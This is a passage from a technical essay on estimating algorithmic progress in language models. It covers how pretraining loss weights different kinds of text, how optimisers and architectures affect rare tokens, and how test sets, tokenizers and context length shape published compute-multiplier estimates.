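Slices with a large exponent use up their reducible loss sooner and lose weight to the others. M no longer has a closed formula, but a computer can find it from Σ r_k M^−b_k = Σ r_k m_k^−b_k. For small gains there is a simple approximation:

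ln M ≈ Σ v_k ln m_k, where v_k = r_k b_k / Σ r_j b_j

The weight v_k is slice k's share of the current rate at which the average loss falls as compute grows. A slice can account for much of the remaining loss and still have a low weight if more compute barely reduces its loss.

Take two slices, prose with an exponent of 0.15 and reasoning with 0.05. At some reference level of compute, let reasoning hold 2% of the reducible loss. The new algorithm has a constant multiplier of 1.5 on prose and 30 on reasoning:

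| Compute relative to the reference | Reasoning's share of reducible loss | Reasoning's weight v for small gains | M |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0% | 0.7% | 1.53 |
| 1,000 | 3.9% | 1.3% | 1.56 |
| 1,000,000 | 7.5% | 2.6% | 1.62 |

After a millionfold increase in compute, reasoning's share has grown to almost four times its original size, but M has barely changed. Because loss on reasoning falls slowly, reasoning stays in the index with a low weight.

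A multiplier can grow much faster than this if the algorithm changes the exponent. Chen and colleagues compared a standard Transformer with one that gains extra layers partway through training. The multiplier was 1.30 at 10^18 training operations and 1.55 at 10^20, a rise that requires an exponent only about 4% larger. In a second set of runs on a different web corpus, they estimated a multiplier of 1.6 at 10^20 operations and projected 2.7 at 10^25. The projection extends far beyond their data, although one run at eight times the largest compute used in the fit did slightly better than the fitted law predicted. Gundlach and colleagues likewise found that the advantage of Transformers over LSTMs grows with compute.

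When M grows with scale, either the slice multipliers are growing or the weights are moving towards slices where the algorithm helps most. In the invented example, a shift of weights alone raised M by about 6% over six orders of magnitude. Chen and colleagues measured a rise of 19% over only two, so a shift of weights probably doesn't explain all of the rise they measured. The average loss isn't enough to tell the two explanations apart, but losses by slice at several scales would be.

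### The argument that the last gains are the deepest

Defenders of loss can accept that easy text dominates the average but argue that its share must shrink as models improve. Gwern Branwen made this argument in *The Scaling Hypothesis*, an essay written after OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020. He follows a model through training and measures its loss in bits per character, where one bit is 0.69 of the units used so far. Random guessing gives a loss of 8 bits. Learning how often each letter occurs lowers it to about 5, learning spelling lowers it to 3 or 4, and learning which words go together lowers it below 3.

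After that the gains become tiny. A model that can't connect the name "Janelle" with "she" and guesses between "he" and "she" loses one bit on the pronoun, which is less than 0.02 bits per character over a sentence of about 70 characters. Calling a character dead ten sentences after describing her as alive adds far less loss per character. Branwen puts human performance at about 0.7 bits per character and thinks the remaining gap between models and people consists of causality, common sense, logic and the understanding of other minds. If he is right, a compute multiplier between two strong models would reflect hard text much more than one between two weak models.

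Wang, Yang and colleagues found some direct evidence for this order of learning. They sorted the tokens of their validation text by subject and compared the average time at which the loss dropped. Books, papers and general web text came first, mathematics and knowledge-heavy text in the middle, and explicit reasoning, question answering and code last. The typical size of a drop was nearly the same in every subject, within about 5% of the overall median. The subjects differed in timing, so code and reasoning should account for a growing share of the fall in loss as training continues. However, these are averages over subjects whose drops overlap, and fewer tokens show a drop later in training.

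The case for pretraining loss as a capability index is strongest when only scale changes. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* found that Transformers of different sizes with the same pretraining loss did equally well on various downstream tasks, provided that the corpus, tokenizer and architecture were the same. The formula would predict this, because adding compute to a fixed algorithm is like applying the same multiplier to every slice, so a given average loss always goes with the same set of slice losses. A new architecture may break that link, yet measuring the effect of new architectures is one of the main uses of a compute multiplier.

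The defence also requires the loss on easy text to be close to its floor. *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* doubts that this holds for web text. A model trained on a general web scrape learns forum styles, celebrity gossip and Reddit posts before it learns any serious mathematics, and it never runs out of such material to learn. The essay argues that better prediction of web text should still help with advanced mathematics, but extremely slowly. On this account, the last bits of loss reduction come mostly from obscure facts and personal habits of style, and only a little from mathematics. Branwen lists a similar possibility among his own reasons for doubt, that a model might learn only surface patterns and facts and never learn to reason.

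Even if the last bits are the deepest, they may be out of reach. A reply to Branwen, *larger language models may disappoint you [or, an eternally unfinished draft]*, accepts that an ideal predictor of text would have to be intelligent. But this is little help in predicting what the next affordable model can do unless one also knows how close to the ideal a model has to get. The reply argues that the enthusiasts' case rests on a single observation, that GPT-3 was clearly smarter than GPT-2. If most valuable abilities lay in a very small range of loss just above the floor, two models could differ greatly in ability while their losses were too close to distinguish with any practical amount of test text.

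*How scaling changes model behavior*, from the newsletter Interconnects, makes the weaker and more plausible claim that small reductions in loss could be disproportionately valuable. This is a good reason to keep lowering the loss, but also a reason to distrust M as a measure of value, since M weights deep and shallow bits equally.

The defence is therefore a testable claim about v_k. Even if a hard slice holds a large share of the remaining loss, its loss still has to be falling at the scale of the comparison, and the test text has to contain enough of the slice for the fall to exceed the noise.

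### Errors in converting loss to compute

Leaving out the floor is an easy mistake, because a power law without one can fit a limited range of data quite well. In the three-slice example, suppose the loss is 2.50, the floor is 1.9, and the new algorithm lowers the loss to 2.47. Applying b = 0.1 to the whole loss gives a multiplier of 1.13, but the correct one is 1.67. Refitting the curve without a floor would give a smaller exponent, about 0.024 at this point, which would almost correct the error for a small gain but not for a large one. For example, going from 2.5 to 2.2 halves the reducible loss and takes 1,024 times the compute, but the curve without a floor predicts about 200 times.

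Branwen's extrapolation from GPT-3 has the same weakness. He uses the curve 2.57 × C^−0.048, which has no floor, and finds that a thousand times more compute would lower the loss to about 1.24 if the curve continues. Gundlach and colleagues' floor of 1.9 is well above that figure. Their text and vocabulary may not be comparable with his, but the difference shows how much such a forecast depends on whether the curve includes a floor.

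Percentage changes in loss are also misleading. Suppose that an algorithm lowers the loss on code by 2%, from 1.00 to 0.98, and the loss on prose by 1%, from 2.500 to 2.475. If the floors are 0.5 for code and 2.2 for prose, and b is 0.1 for both, the slice multiplier is 2.4 on prose but only 1.5 on code, even though the loss on code fell by a larger percentage. The same percentage reduction also gives a larger multiplier as the loss approaches its floor. Once the loss on prose has reached 2.3, another 1% reduction gives a multiplier of almost 14.

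Multiplying the slice gains together gives a much larger error, because each gain applies only to its own part of the text. In the example, 1.5 × 3 × 30 is 135, about 80 times the true M.

Multiplying gains is correct when each change is measured against the previous version at the same loss. One of Chen and colleagues' redesigned Transformers had a multiplier of 1.34 over the standard one at 10^20 operations. Adding layers during training gave a further 1.16 over the redesigned version, and the product is the 1.55 they report. Multiplying can give the wrong total when each change was measured separately against a common baseline. Gundlach and colleagues found that multiplying the separate gains of the changes they studied gave a predicted multiplier of 21.7 relative to an LSTM, while all the changes together gave 7.9.

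## Whether algorithmic changes help common and rare text equally

Weighting by token frequency biases an estimate of progress only when an algorithm helps some slices more than others. Few researchers have measured slice multipliers directly, but several have changed one part of training and compared the effects on common and rare tokens. Some changes help rare tokens most, while others seem to help common tokens at the expense of rare ones.

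### Gradient descent, Adam and rare words

An optimiser is the rule that adjusts a model's parameters during training, using the gradient, which describes how the loss would respond to a small change in each parameter. Plain gradient descent moves every parameter in proportion to its gradient. Adam, the usual choice for language models, also divides each parameter's update by a running estimate of the size of its recent gradients, so parameters with small gradients still move at a reasonable speed.

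In *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models*, Kunstner, Yadav and colleagues (2024) trained GPT2-Small on Wikipedia articles from WikiText-103, with Adam and with gradient descent. They sorted the token types by frequency and split them into ten groups, each covering about 10% of the tokens. Adam lowered the loss on all ten groups. Gradient descent made little or no progress on the rare types, and after 15,000 steps its loss on the rarest tenth of the tokens was still higher than before training began. The pattern was the same on the validation text, so Adam wasn't just memorising rare words.

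In a toy model, gradient descent learns rare tokens more slowly than common ones, but sign descent, a simplified version of Adam, learns both at the same speed. Suppose that each token type has its own parameter, which starts some distance from its best value. The average loss weights type k by its frequency π_k, so the gradient on that parameter is proportional to π_k. After t steps of size α, gradient descent leaves a fraction (1 − απ_k)^t of the distance. The step size can't go much above 1/π_1, where π_1 is the frequency of the most common type, or training becomes unstable. If the most common type makes up 5% of the text and α is 20, that type reaches its best value in a single step. A type 1,000 times rarer covers only 0.1% of its remaining distance per step and still has 37% of the original distance left after 1,000 steps. Sign descent uses only the sign of the gradient, so a type's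 frequency doesn't affect how fast its parameter moves.

For a simple classification problem, Kunstner and colleagues proved that the loss on class k shrinks like 1/(π_k t) under gradient descent, where π_k is the frequency of the class and t is training time. Under sign descent, the loss shrinks exponentially at a rate that doesn't depend on frequency. Gradient descent therefore needs 1,000 times as long to reach a given loss on a class that is 1,000 times rarer. In this idealised problem, the slice multiplier of sign descent over gradient descent is inversely proportional to the frequency of the class.

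Kunstner and colleagues also tested whether frequency was the cause of Adam's advantage over gradient descent. They added about 10,000 new classes with five images each to a standard set of handwritten digits, so that the new classes made up half of the data. Gradient descent made almost no progress on that half, although it learned the same classes within 200 steps when trained on them alone. Giving rare classes more weight in the training loss also helped gradient descent. They don't claim that frequency is the only reason for Adam's advantage.

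Adam's advantage on rare tokens shows up clearly in the average loss, though the average understates it. A single rare class with 1% of the data would hardly affect the average, but language has so many rare types that, although each is negligible, together they make up a large part of the text. Since Adam has long been standard, the result matters mostly for estimates that include older models trained without it.

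### Where Adam falls short

Adam learns rare tokens much faster than gradient descent, but Kar (2026) shows in *Why Adaptive Optimizers Underestimate Rare Tokens* that it can settle on probabilities that are too low for them. The last layer of a language model gives each token type a score, and a higher score means a higher probability. On most steps a rare type doesn't occur, and its gradient pushes the score down slightly. When the type does occur, a much larger gradient pushes the score up. Under gradient descent these pushes balance when the predicted probability equals the type's true frequency. Adam divides each push by the recent gradient size, which is largest just after the type has occurred. It therefore shrinks the upward push a lot and the downward pushes that follow less and less.

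Kar solves for the resulting balance in a model that ignores context, with a version of Adam that lacks momentum and a token that appears at regular intervals. The predicted probability, as a fraction of the true frequency, tends to

ρ = κ / (2(e^(κ/2) − 1)), where κ = (1 − β₂) / (qB)

Here q is the token's frequency, B is the number of tokens in a training batch, and β₂ is a setting that controls how slowly Adam's estimate of gradient size decays. When κ is 1, the token gets 77% of its proper probability, which adds 0.26 to its loss. When κ is 5, it gets 22%, which adds 1.5. Changing the learning rate doesn't remove the bias. In simulations where tokens arrived at random, the shortfall at large κ was larger than the formula predicts. Kar also trained a small language model on artificial text with known probabilities, and the optimisers with this bias fitted those probabilities less well.

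The two results are compatible because κ depends on the batch size. Kunstner and colleagues used batches of about 524,000 tokens. With β₂ at the common default of 0.999, a token that occurred only once in their corpus would have a κ of about 0.2, and the formula gives a shortfall of only 5%. In an example from Kar, with batches of 4,096 tokens and a β₂ of 0.95, κ exceeds 1 for every type rarer than about one token in 82,000. Batches a thousand times larger would move that threshold to one in 82 million. The bias is therefore probably a bigger problem in small experiments, which are often used to compare algorithms, than in large training runs.

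### Muon and rare facts

The 2025 paper *Muon* reports that the optimiser of the same name, from 2024, reached any given average loss with 48–52% of the operations that Adam with weight decay needed, a compute multiplier of about 2. *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) examines where this gain comes from.

The gradient of a weight matrix is a sum of directions, each with its own strength. Directions shared by many training examples tend to be strong. The Muon optimizer sets all the strengths to the same value before it updates the matrix, so the model can learn associations that are rare in the training data about as fast as common ones.

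Wang, Zhang and colleagues first trained a model with 160 million parameters on FineWeb, a large collection of web text. After 10,000 steps, the validation loss was 3.57 with Muon and 3.92 with Adam. When they used Muon only for the parts of the network thought to store facts, the loss was 3.59, so these parts account for nearly all of the gain. When they used it only for the parts that determine which earlier tokens the model attends to, the loss was 3.89, hardly better than with Adam.

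Those figures are averages over all tokens. The evidence on rare text comes from a separate experiment with questions about invented people, such as their birthdays and employers. The most common person appeared in 196,608 training questions, and each of the 16,384 rarest appeared in six. With every optimiser, the model learned the facts about the most common people almost perfectly. For rare people, Adam did better than gradient descent, and Muon did substantially better than Adam.

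Half of the 32,768 people in that dataset belong to the rarest group, but only about 6% of the questions are about them. An average over the questions therefore gives little weight to the group on which Muon's advantage was largest. If the same holds for web text, Muon's multiplier of about 2 is too low for rare facts and too high for common ones. This experiment doesn't show how large those errors are, because it measured accuracy at one model size rather than how much more compute Adam would need to catch up.

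One advantage of the experiment over slicing by token type is that it tests rare associations rather than rare vocabulary. The answer to a question about someone's birthplace might be "Miami", a fairly common word, but the link between Miami and that person is rare. However, recalling a fact is still much simpler than reasoning.

### Weight decay

Weight decay shrinks a model's parameters slightly at every step, which often makes training more stable. Pinto, Galanti and Balestriero (2024), in *The Fair Language Model Paradox*, found that it can also damage a model's predictions of rare tokens while the average loss changes much less. They trained models with between 270 million and 3 billion parameters on film reviews, using several strengths of weight decay. They then computed both the ordinary average loss and a token-balanced loss, which averages the loss within each token type first and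 then gives every type equal weight:

| Weight decay | Average training loss | Token-balanced training loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.051 | 0.066 |
| 0.1 | 0.052 | 0.070 |
| 0.3 | 0.054 | 0.078 |
| 0.5 | 0.056 | 0.090 |
| 1.0 | 0.068 | 0.163 |

Increasing weight decay from zero to the strongest setting raised the average loss by 0.017 and the token-balanced loss by 0.097, almost six times as much. This happens because weight decay shrinks the parameters for every token type, but a rare type has few examples to counteract the shrinkage. In a simplified mathematical model, Pinto and colleagues show that the best solution ignores every type that occurs less often than a threshold. The threshold rises with the square of the weight decay, so doubling the decay quadruples it.

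These are training losses on text the models had nearly memorised. The models went through the 25,000 reviews about 26 times, and a loss of 0.051 means they typically gave the right token a probability of 95%. Pretraining usually goes through most of its text about once, so the effect there could be much smaller.

The average loss also got worse in this experiment, so it doesn't show an algorithm improving the average while harming rare tokens. But Pinto and colleagues cite earlier work in which weight decay lowered the average loss towards the end of large training runs. If it also harmed rare tokens in those runs, the lower average would reflect progress that didn't extend to rare text. The average could plausibly overstate progress in this way, but nobody has shown both effects in the same run.

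### Tuning by the average

Developers usually tune settings such as the batch size by choosing whichever gives the lowest average loss. *Better Language Model with Hypernym Class Prediction* (Bai, Sordoni and colleagues, 2022) gives a small example of how this can fail to help rare words. It compares two Transformers that differed only in batch size, 64 sequences versus 128. The model with the smaller batch had a perplexity 0.9 lower. Across occurrences of certain nouns in the test text, that model gave the noun a higher probability than the other model did more often than not in every frequency band except the rarest.

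The result is suggestive but weak. At the perplexities of 30 to 37 that the smaller models reached, a perplexity gap of 0.9 is a loss difference of only 0.02 to 0.03, hardly more than the variation between random seeds. Counting wins also ignores their size, so a model can win most of the comparisons in a frequency band and still have a higher loss there. The comparison covered only nouns that occurred fewer than 6,000 times in a corpus of 103 million words, so even its most common band contained no very common words.

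Kar's bias might explain the result if Bai and colleagues trained with Adam at its default settings. Their batches of 64 sequences had 150 tokens per sequence, or 9,600 tokens in total. At that size, κ in Kar's formula exceeds 1 for words that occur fewer than about 11 times in the corpus. With 128 sequences per batch, the threshold is about five occurrences. The smaller batch could therefore have improved the model overall while worsening its predictions of the rarest words.

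The paper's main proposal had the opposite effect. Early in training, Bai and colleagues replaced many of the rarer nouns with a broader category from a dictionary database, so that a model learned to predict "metallic element" before it had to choose between "magnesium" and "iron". Rare words can then share what the model learns about their category. This improved predictions in every frequency band, and the improvement was largest for the rarest words. They tried several schedules for switching from categories to words, and three of their results show how choosing by the average can go wrong:

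| Training schedule | Perplexity on all words | Perplexity on the replaced nouns | Perplexity on other words |
|---|---|---|---|
| No categories | 34.50 | 348.87 | 22.07 |
| Categories, best average | 34.05 | 341.33 | 21.96 |
| Categories, best on replaced nouns | 34.26 | 338.14 | 22.07 |

The schedule with the best average loss lowered loss by 0.022 on the replaced nouns and by 0.005 on all other words. Another schedule lowered it by 0.031 on the nouns and not at all on the other words. A developer who looked only at the average would choose the first schedule, because the replaced nouns make up only about a sixth of the words and a small gain on the rest can outweigh a larger one on the nouns. These differences are about as small as the variation between seeds, so the table illustrates how the choice works but doesn't establish which schedule is better.

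Bai and colleagues noticed that, without categories, extra training worsened predictions of the rare nouns. Their models went through a fairly small corpus many times, so overfitting is a likely reason. A slice multiplier then has no clear meaning, because more compute moves the old algorithm further from the target.

### Recurrent networks and distant text

Architectures can also be uneven depending on how far back in the text the useful information lies. The LSTM that fell behind on later tokens in Kaplan and colleagues' comparison is a recurrent network, which reads text one token at a time and must compress everything it has read into a memory of fixed size. A Transformer can use attention to look back directly at any earlier token in its context.

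*A Comparative Analysis of Attention versus State-Space Models for In-Context Learning* (2026) collects theorems on the memory limits of recurrent models. To recall arbitrary items from a text perfectly, a recurrent model needs memory proportional to the text's length. A two-layer Transformer can copy strings that are far too long for any model with a fixed memory. More training doesn't change this, so a recurrent network of a given size might never catch up on tokens that require exact recall from a long text.

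This advantage shows up in the average only if the test text gives the model long contexts. Suppose that a Transformer has a multiplier of 1 over a recurrent network on the first 100 tokens of a context and 5 on all later ones. Suppose also that every position has the same reducible loss and that the exponent b in the combination formula is 0.1. The overall multiplier is then 2.2 if the test text comes in pieces of 200 tokens, and 4.2 for the same models if the pieces are 1,000 tokens long. The overall multiplier for Transformers therefore depends on context length as well as on the kind of text.

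Late positions are common in long texts, so they have noticeable weight in the average loss. But position is only a rough guide to which tokens depend on distant text. Most words near the end of a long article still depend mainly on the sentence they are in. Probably few tokens depend on a name or number from several pages earlier, and the loss on late positions averages them with all the others.

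### A token-by-token comparison of two architectures

In *Comparing Transformers and Hybrid Models at the Token Level*, Li and Merrill (2026) compare Olmo 3 7B, a Transformer, with Olmo Hybrid 7B, which mixes attention with recurrent layers. Both models have about seven billion parameters and the same tokenizer, and their data and training recipes closely match, so the difference between them should come mostly from the architecture. Li and Merrill ran both models on books, news, Wikipedia, scientific papers, Python code and web pages, in sequences of 8,192 tokens, and subtracted one model's loss from the other's at every token.

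The hybrid had a lower loss on most kinds of token, but by different amounts. In prose, its advantage was 0.0384 on content words, such as nouns, verbs and adjectives, and 0.0238 on function words, such as "the" and "of". The advantage nearly vanished when the token completed a phrase that had already appeared in the text, and it was smaller on closing brackets than on opening ones. The difference between content and function words remained after controls for token frequency, difficulty, position and several other factors, so it isn't only due to content words being rarer.

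These results fit what the two kinds of layer do well. Attention can find an earlier phrase and copy it, or find the bracket that needs closing. Recurrent layers are better suited to tracking things that change. For example, if a program sets a to 1 and c to 3 and then swaps them, a model has to follow the swap to predict that a is now 3. Under standard assumptions, a Transformer with a fixed number of layers can't solve the general version of this problem. In artificial tests, the hybrid was better at remembering which of two people had a certain role or which object had a certain property, while the Transformer was better at choosing the right closing bracket.

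A larger gain in loss on content words doesn't necessarily mean a larger slice multiplier. If δ is the improvement on a slice and R is the Transformer's reducible loss there, the slice multiplier is

m = (1 − δ/R)^(−1/b)

With b = 0.1, an R of 0.6 for both kinds of word would give multipliers of about 1.9 for content words and 1.5 for function words. If R were only 0.3 for function words, which are easier to predict, their multiplier would be about 2.3, larger than the one for content words. Both values of R are invented, and finding the real ones would require training each architecture at several levels of compute. The same problem affects every study here that reports only differences in loss.

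Li and Merrill also trained a Transformer, a hybrid and a purely recurrent model, each with about one billion parameters. The loss on all tokens together obscured the differences between them. The two models with attention beat the recurrent one on tokens that a model could copy from earlier in the text. The differences among all three were clearer on non-copied tokens of the kinds that favour hybrids. Selecting these tokens is useful for diagnosis but would be a poor basis for a headline multiplier, because hybrids were already known to do well on them.

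### From rare tokens to rare skills

Most of this evidence concerns rare words, which are a poor proxy for rare reasoning. An optimiser could have a modest multiplier on one of Kunstner and colleagues' most common token groups and a very large one on the proof steps within that group, or the reverse, and the published curves would look the same.

The mechanism behind Adam's advantage might also extend to reasoning. Kunstner and colleagues suggest that the hidden rules needed to understand a paragraph may also have a long tail of rare cases, and that Adam could help with these if the middle layers of a network represent them. In Michaud and colleagues' theory, a skill that helps on one token in 100,000 contributes little to the gradient, even if the words involved are common. Under plain gradient descent, a model would learn such a skill slowly for the same reason it learns rare words slowly.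 If so, optimisers that even out the speed of learning would help rare skills more than the average loss indicates. Muon's results on rare facts are some evidence for this, but they come from a memory test.

The evidence that average loss understates progress is therefore strongest for optimisers, where experiments on several kinds of model agree with a proven mechanism. The evidence that it overstates progress comes from a small tuning comparison and from weight decay in models that had memorised their data. Differences between architectures depend more on the kind of computation a token needs than on how common the token is, so the direction of the bias varies with the architectures compared and with the text. Apart from the seven-billion-parameter pair, the models are small by 2026 standards.

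Li and Merrill's method could directly test how algorithmic changes affect reasoning. It needs two models with the same tokenizer and a way to label tokens, so a researcher could run it on worked solutions, labeling calculated steps separately from copied and formulaic ones. Repeating this with each algorithm at several levels of compute would let the researcher convert the differences in loss into slice multipliers for reasoning.

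## The test texts behind published estimates, and how to choose one

Published estimates of algorithmic progress use only a few test texts. Researchers mostly chose them because many older models already had scores on them or because they were easy to obtain. The weights depend on the text and on the vocabulary, tokenizer and context length that researchers use with it.

### News, encyclopedia articles and web pages

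Penn Treebank is a collection of articles from the *Wall Street Journal*. Language modellers use a simplified version with a vocabulary of 10,000 words. It is in lower case, has little punctuation, and shows every number as the letter N. A single "unknown" symbol replaces every word outside the vocabulary, which is about one word in twenty.

These simplifications change what the average measures. Thousands of rare words become one very common type, and a model gets full credit for predicting that a rare word comes next, even if it can't tell which one. In the earlier multiplication, 37 × 24 = 740 + 148 = 888, all five numbers would become N. Penn Treebank therefore gives arithmetic zero weight, since a model that can't multiply would predict these numbers as well as one that can.

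WikiText consists of Wikipedia articles that editors rated as good or featured, and it keeps capital letters, punctuation and numbers. Its two versions, WikiText-2 and WikiText-103, have the same test articles, but WikiText-103 has a larger training set and vocabulary. Ho and colleagues give typical vocabularies of about 22,000 entries for WikiText-2 and 268,000 for WikiText-103. With the smaller vocabulary, more words in the test articles become the unknown symbol, so the token weights differ between the two versions. Encyclopedia prose has many names, dates and places, usually reports results without working through them, and contains almost no code or dialogue.

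FineWeb and C4 are both filtered collections of public web pages, such as news, blogs, shops and forums. They probably contain more code and worked mathematics than WikiText, but the amounts depend on what people publish and what the filters keep. Loss on either collection mostly measures how well a model predicts general prose.

### Vocabulary and tokenizer

The unknown symbol can make a worse model look better. Huang, Wan and colleagues (2020), in *CoTK*, trained a recurrent network on image captions several times and changed only the size of its vocabulary. Words outside the vocabulary became the unknown symbol. They also calculated a corrected perplexity, which divides the probability of the unknown symbol evenly among the rare words it replaces:

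| Vocabulary | Ordinary perplexity | Corrected perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| 30,765 | 14.15 | 14.17 |
| 12,555 | 13.74 | 14.10 |
| 4,062 | 12.69 | 15.30 |
| 1,900 | 11.49 | 17.13 |

Ordinary perplexity improves as the vocabulary shrinks, and would reach a perfect 1 with a one-entry vocabulary. Corrected perplexity gets worse once the vocabulary falls below about 12,000 words. From the top row to the bottom one, the ordinary loss falls by about 8%. If loss scales as compute to the power −0.05, as on Kaplan and colleagues' curve, that drop would correspond to about 5 times as much compute, even though the network got worse at predicting the captions.

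Modern tokenizers avoid the unknown symbol by splitting rare words into pieces, but they cause a similar problem, because loss per token depends on how many tokens a text has. Suppose that two models with different tokenizers read the same 1,000 bytes of text, where a byte is the unit computers use to store text:

| Model | Tokens | Loss per token | Total loss | Loss per byte |
|---|---|---|---|---|
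| A | 200 | 3.00 | 600 | 0.600 |
| B | 250 | 2.50 | 625 | 0.625 |

The total loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that a model gave to the whole text. A's total is lower, so it gave the text a higher probability than B did. Comparing loss per token would instead favor B by a wide margin, which would convert to a multiplier of nearly 40 on the same curve. Dividing the total by the number of bytes gives a fair comparison, because the number of bytes doesn't depend on the tokenizer. It is slightly imperfect because a tokenizer could split the same text in several ways and the calculation counts only one of them.

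Loss per byte also weights each kind of text by its share of the bytes, which doesn't depend on the tokenizer. Suppose that a text has 9,000 bytes of prose and 1,000 bytes of digits, and that a tokenizer averages 4.5 bytes per token on prose. Digits make up 14% of the tokens if the tokenizer puts three digits in each token and 33% if it gives each digit its own token, but they make up 10% of the bytes either way. For two models with the same tokenizer, loss per byte is loss per token times a constant, so both measures give the same compute multiplier.

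Bytes are a poor unit for comparing languages, because UTF-8 uses one byte for an English letter and three for most Chinese characters. Converting to loss per byte also can't fix most old results on Penn Treebank, because a loss that counts the unknown symbol as a word doesn't show how well the model would have predicted the word it replaced. Huang and colleagues' correction for this needs the probability the model gave the symbol each time it appeared, and a published average doesn't include those probabilities.

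### Context length

Models read a limited amount of text at once, so evaluators cut a long test text into windows. Without overlap, the first tokens in each window have almost no context. Evaluators can give every scored token a long context by overlapping the windows and scoring only the last part of each. The stride is the distance from the start of one window to the start of the next. According to Ho and colleagues, a larger stride can raise perplexity by about 10% at realistic settings, with the same model and text.

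The measured advantage of Transformers over recurrent networks depends on context length, because a short window doesn't test how well an algorithm uses distant text. If a proof uses a result from 2,000 tokens earlier and the context window holds only the last 128, no algorithm can reduce the part of the loss that depends on that result.

If the estimate is meant to count longer contexts as progress, each model should use the longest context it can handle. If it is meant to measure how well an algorithm learns from a given amount of compute, it is better to give both models the same context windows. Mixing the two approaches gives a multiplier that is hard to interpret.

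### How Ho and colleagues reached eight months

Ho and colleagues used three test sets, Penn Treebank, WikiText-2 and WikiText-103. Because the two WikiText sets share their test articles, there are really only two bodies of text. Of the more than 400 models they collected, about 231 had all the information the analysis needed. They fitted this equation to those models' losses:

L = exp[α₀ − α_year × (Y − Y₀) − α_param × ln(N/N₀)] + exp[β₀ − β_year × (Y − Y₀) − β_data × ln(D/D₀)]

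Y is the publication date, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens in the training set. Y₀, N₀ and D₀ are reference values. The two terms are Hoffmann and colleagues' terms for finite model size and finite data, but each also shrinks by a constant percentage every year. The equation has no floor, because the data gave poor estimates of one.

The yearly shrinkage represents algorithmic progress. With the fitted values β_year = 0.038 and β_data = 0.030, a year of progress has the same effect on the second term as multiplying the data by e^(0.038/0.030), or about 3.5. For parameters, the values are −0.001 and 0.083, which give a factor of about 0.99, so there is almost no progress in their use. Compute is proportional to N × D, so the two factors multiply to about 3.5 a year, and the required compute halves every 6.6 months. The median over repeated fits on resampled data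 was 6.1 months.

The result is fragile because it depends on dividing by β_data, which is small and has a 90% interval of 0.020 to 0.050. If β_year stayed at 0.038, data efficiency would grow by a factor of 6.7 per year at the low end of that interval and 2.1 at the high end. The equation also attributes nearly all of the progress to better use of data, although it can't distinguish that from better data.

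The headline figure of about eight months is based on a median of 7.5 months from combining several versions of the equation. The final paper's abstract gives a 90% interval of about 2 to 22 months, but its results section gives 1.7 to 22.5 months as a 95% interval. Halving every 22 months is a gain of about 1.5 times a year, while halving every 2 months is a gain of 64 times a year, a rate that Ho and colleagues say there is reason to doubt. The preprint had a narrower interval of 5 to 14 months, before they corrected errors in the data and changed how they combined the versions of the equation.

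They also tested how much the halving time depends on particular choices:

| Analysis | Median halving time (months) | 90% interval (months) |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred equation | 6.1 | 3.3 to 11.3 |
| Adding a term for vocabulary size | 5.5 | 2.6 to 11.8 |
| Adding a floor | 5.4 | 2.4 to 10.8 |
| Only models trained on a test set's training text but not its test text | 5.7 | 1.7 to 12.6 |
| Allowing for similar results from the same paper | 4.5 | 1.5 to 9.9 |

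The medians are fairly stable, and all are shorter than eight months. But when Ho and colleagues counted every pass over the training data, assuming a single pass where papers gave no number, the median was 1.7 months and the interval ran from −7.3 to 20.2 months. They distrust that version because some papers report hundreds of passes, and a model learns less from each additional pass. Still, the finding of progress depends partly on how one counts the training data.

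### One rate for three test sets

The preferred equation lets α₀ and β₀ differ between test sets but assumes the same rate of progress on all three. This is justified if algorithmic improvements help equally on each. But if newer methods helped more on news than on encyclopedia articles, the equation would average the two rates and hide the difference. It also can't be used for one of the simplest checks for weighting bias, seeing whether two texts give different rates.

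Ho and colleagues tried five versions in which at least one rate of progress could vary by test set. They judged each version by fitting it to all models but one and predicting the one left out. With every equation at its best setting, all five had lower errors than the preferred equation, the lowest being about 0.042 against about 0.047. They kept the shared rate because it needs fewer parameters, performs nearly as well and gives a single number.

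This is weak evidence that the rates differ. Several versions with shared rates also did slightly better than the preferred one, including one with separate scaling exponents for Transformers, so differences of this size may mean little. Ho and colleagues don't report separate halving times for each test set, but their data and code are public, so someone could calculate them.

### Different reference levels

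Ho and colleagues also estimated progress without the equation. They chose an older model's loss as a reference and looked at how much compute later models needed to match it. The preprint by Ho and colleagues used three reference models: GPT-2, Megatron-LM from Nvidia and Gopher from DeepMind. The final version by Ho and colleagues kept only Megatron-LM and added ALiBi, a Transformer with a different way of encoding word positions:

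| Reference model | Halving time in the preprint (months) | Halving time in the final version (months) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 5.9 | not reported |
| Gopher | 6.9 | not reported |
| Megatron-LM | 14.9 | 11.7 |
| ALiBi | not reported | 16.6 |

The preprint's figures range from about 1.7 to 4.1 times per year, probably because each comparison contains only a few models. A change in weights, with different tokens still improving at lower loss, is a less likely explanation. The models in the Megatron-LM comparison had losses between 2.87 and 3.06, which overlaps with the range of 2.79 to 2.93 in the GPT-2 comparison, yet the halving times differ by a factor of 2.5. Ho and colleagues don't rely on this method, partly because the answer depends on the reference and partly because there is little data.

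The final version also revised the compute multiplier for Hoffmann and colleagues' recipe for dividing compute between model size and data. The multiplier is now 1.25 at the scale of GPT-2 and 1.6 at the scale of PaLM, down from 1.75 and 4 in the preprint.

### Their checks on tokenization and context

In one check, Ho and colleagues added a term proportional to the logarithm of the vocabulary size, which changed the median only from 6.1 to 5.5 months. They suggest the change was small because models evaluated on the same test set usually have vocabularies of similar size. That would also limit what the check can show, because the separate constants for each test set would already absorb most of the effect of vocabulary size.

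Ho and colleagues cite a case in which switching the same LSTM from whole words to word pieces lowered its perplexity by about 30%. That equals more than three years of algorithmic progress at their estimated rate of about 10% a year. They expect the switch to appear in the data as a single jump around the time of the first GPT models, which might exaggerate progress in that period. WikiText also contains artefacts from its preparation, such as extra symbols around punctuation inside numbers, and undoing these lowered perplexity by about another 10% in one case. Ho and colleagues think such differences are mostly noise and too small to explain the trend, but they acknowledge that researchers may have adopted more favourable evaluation methods over time.

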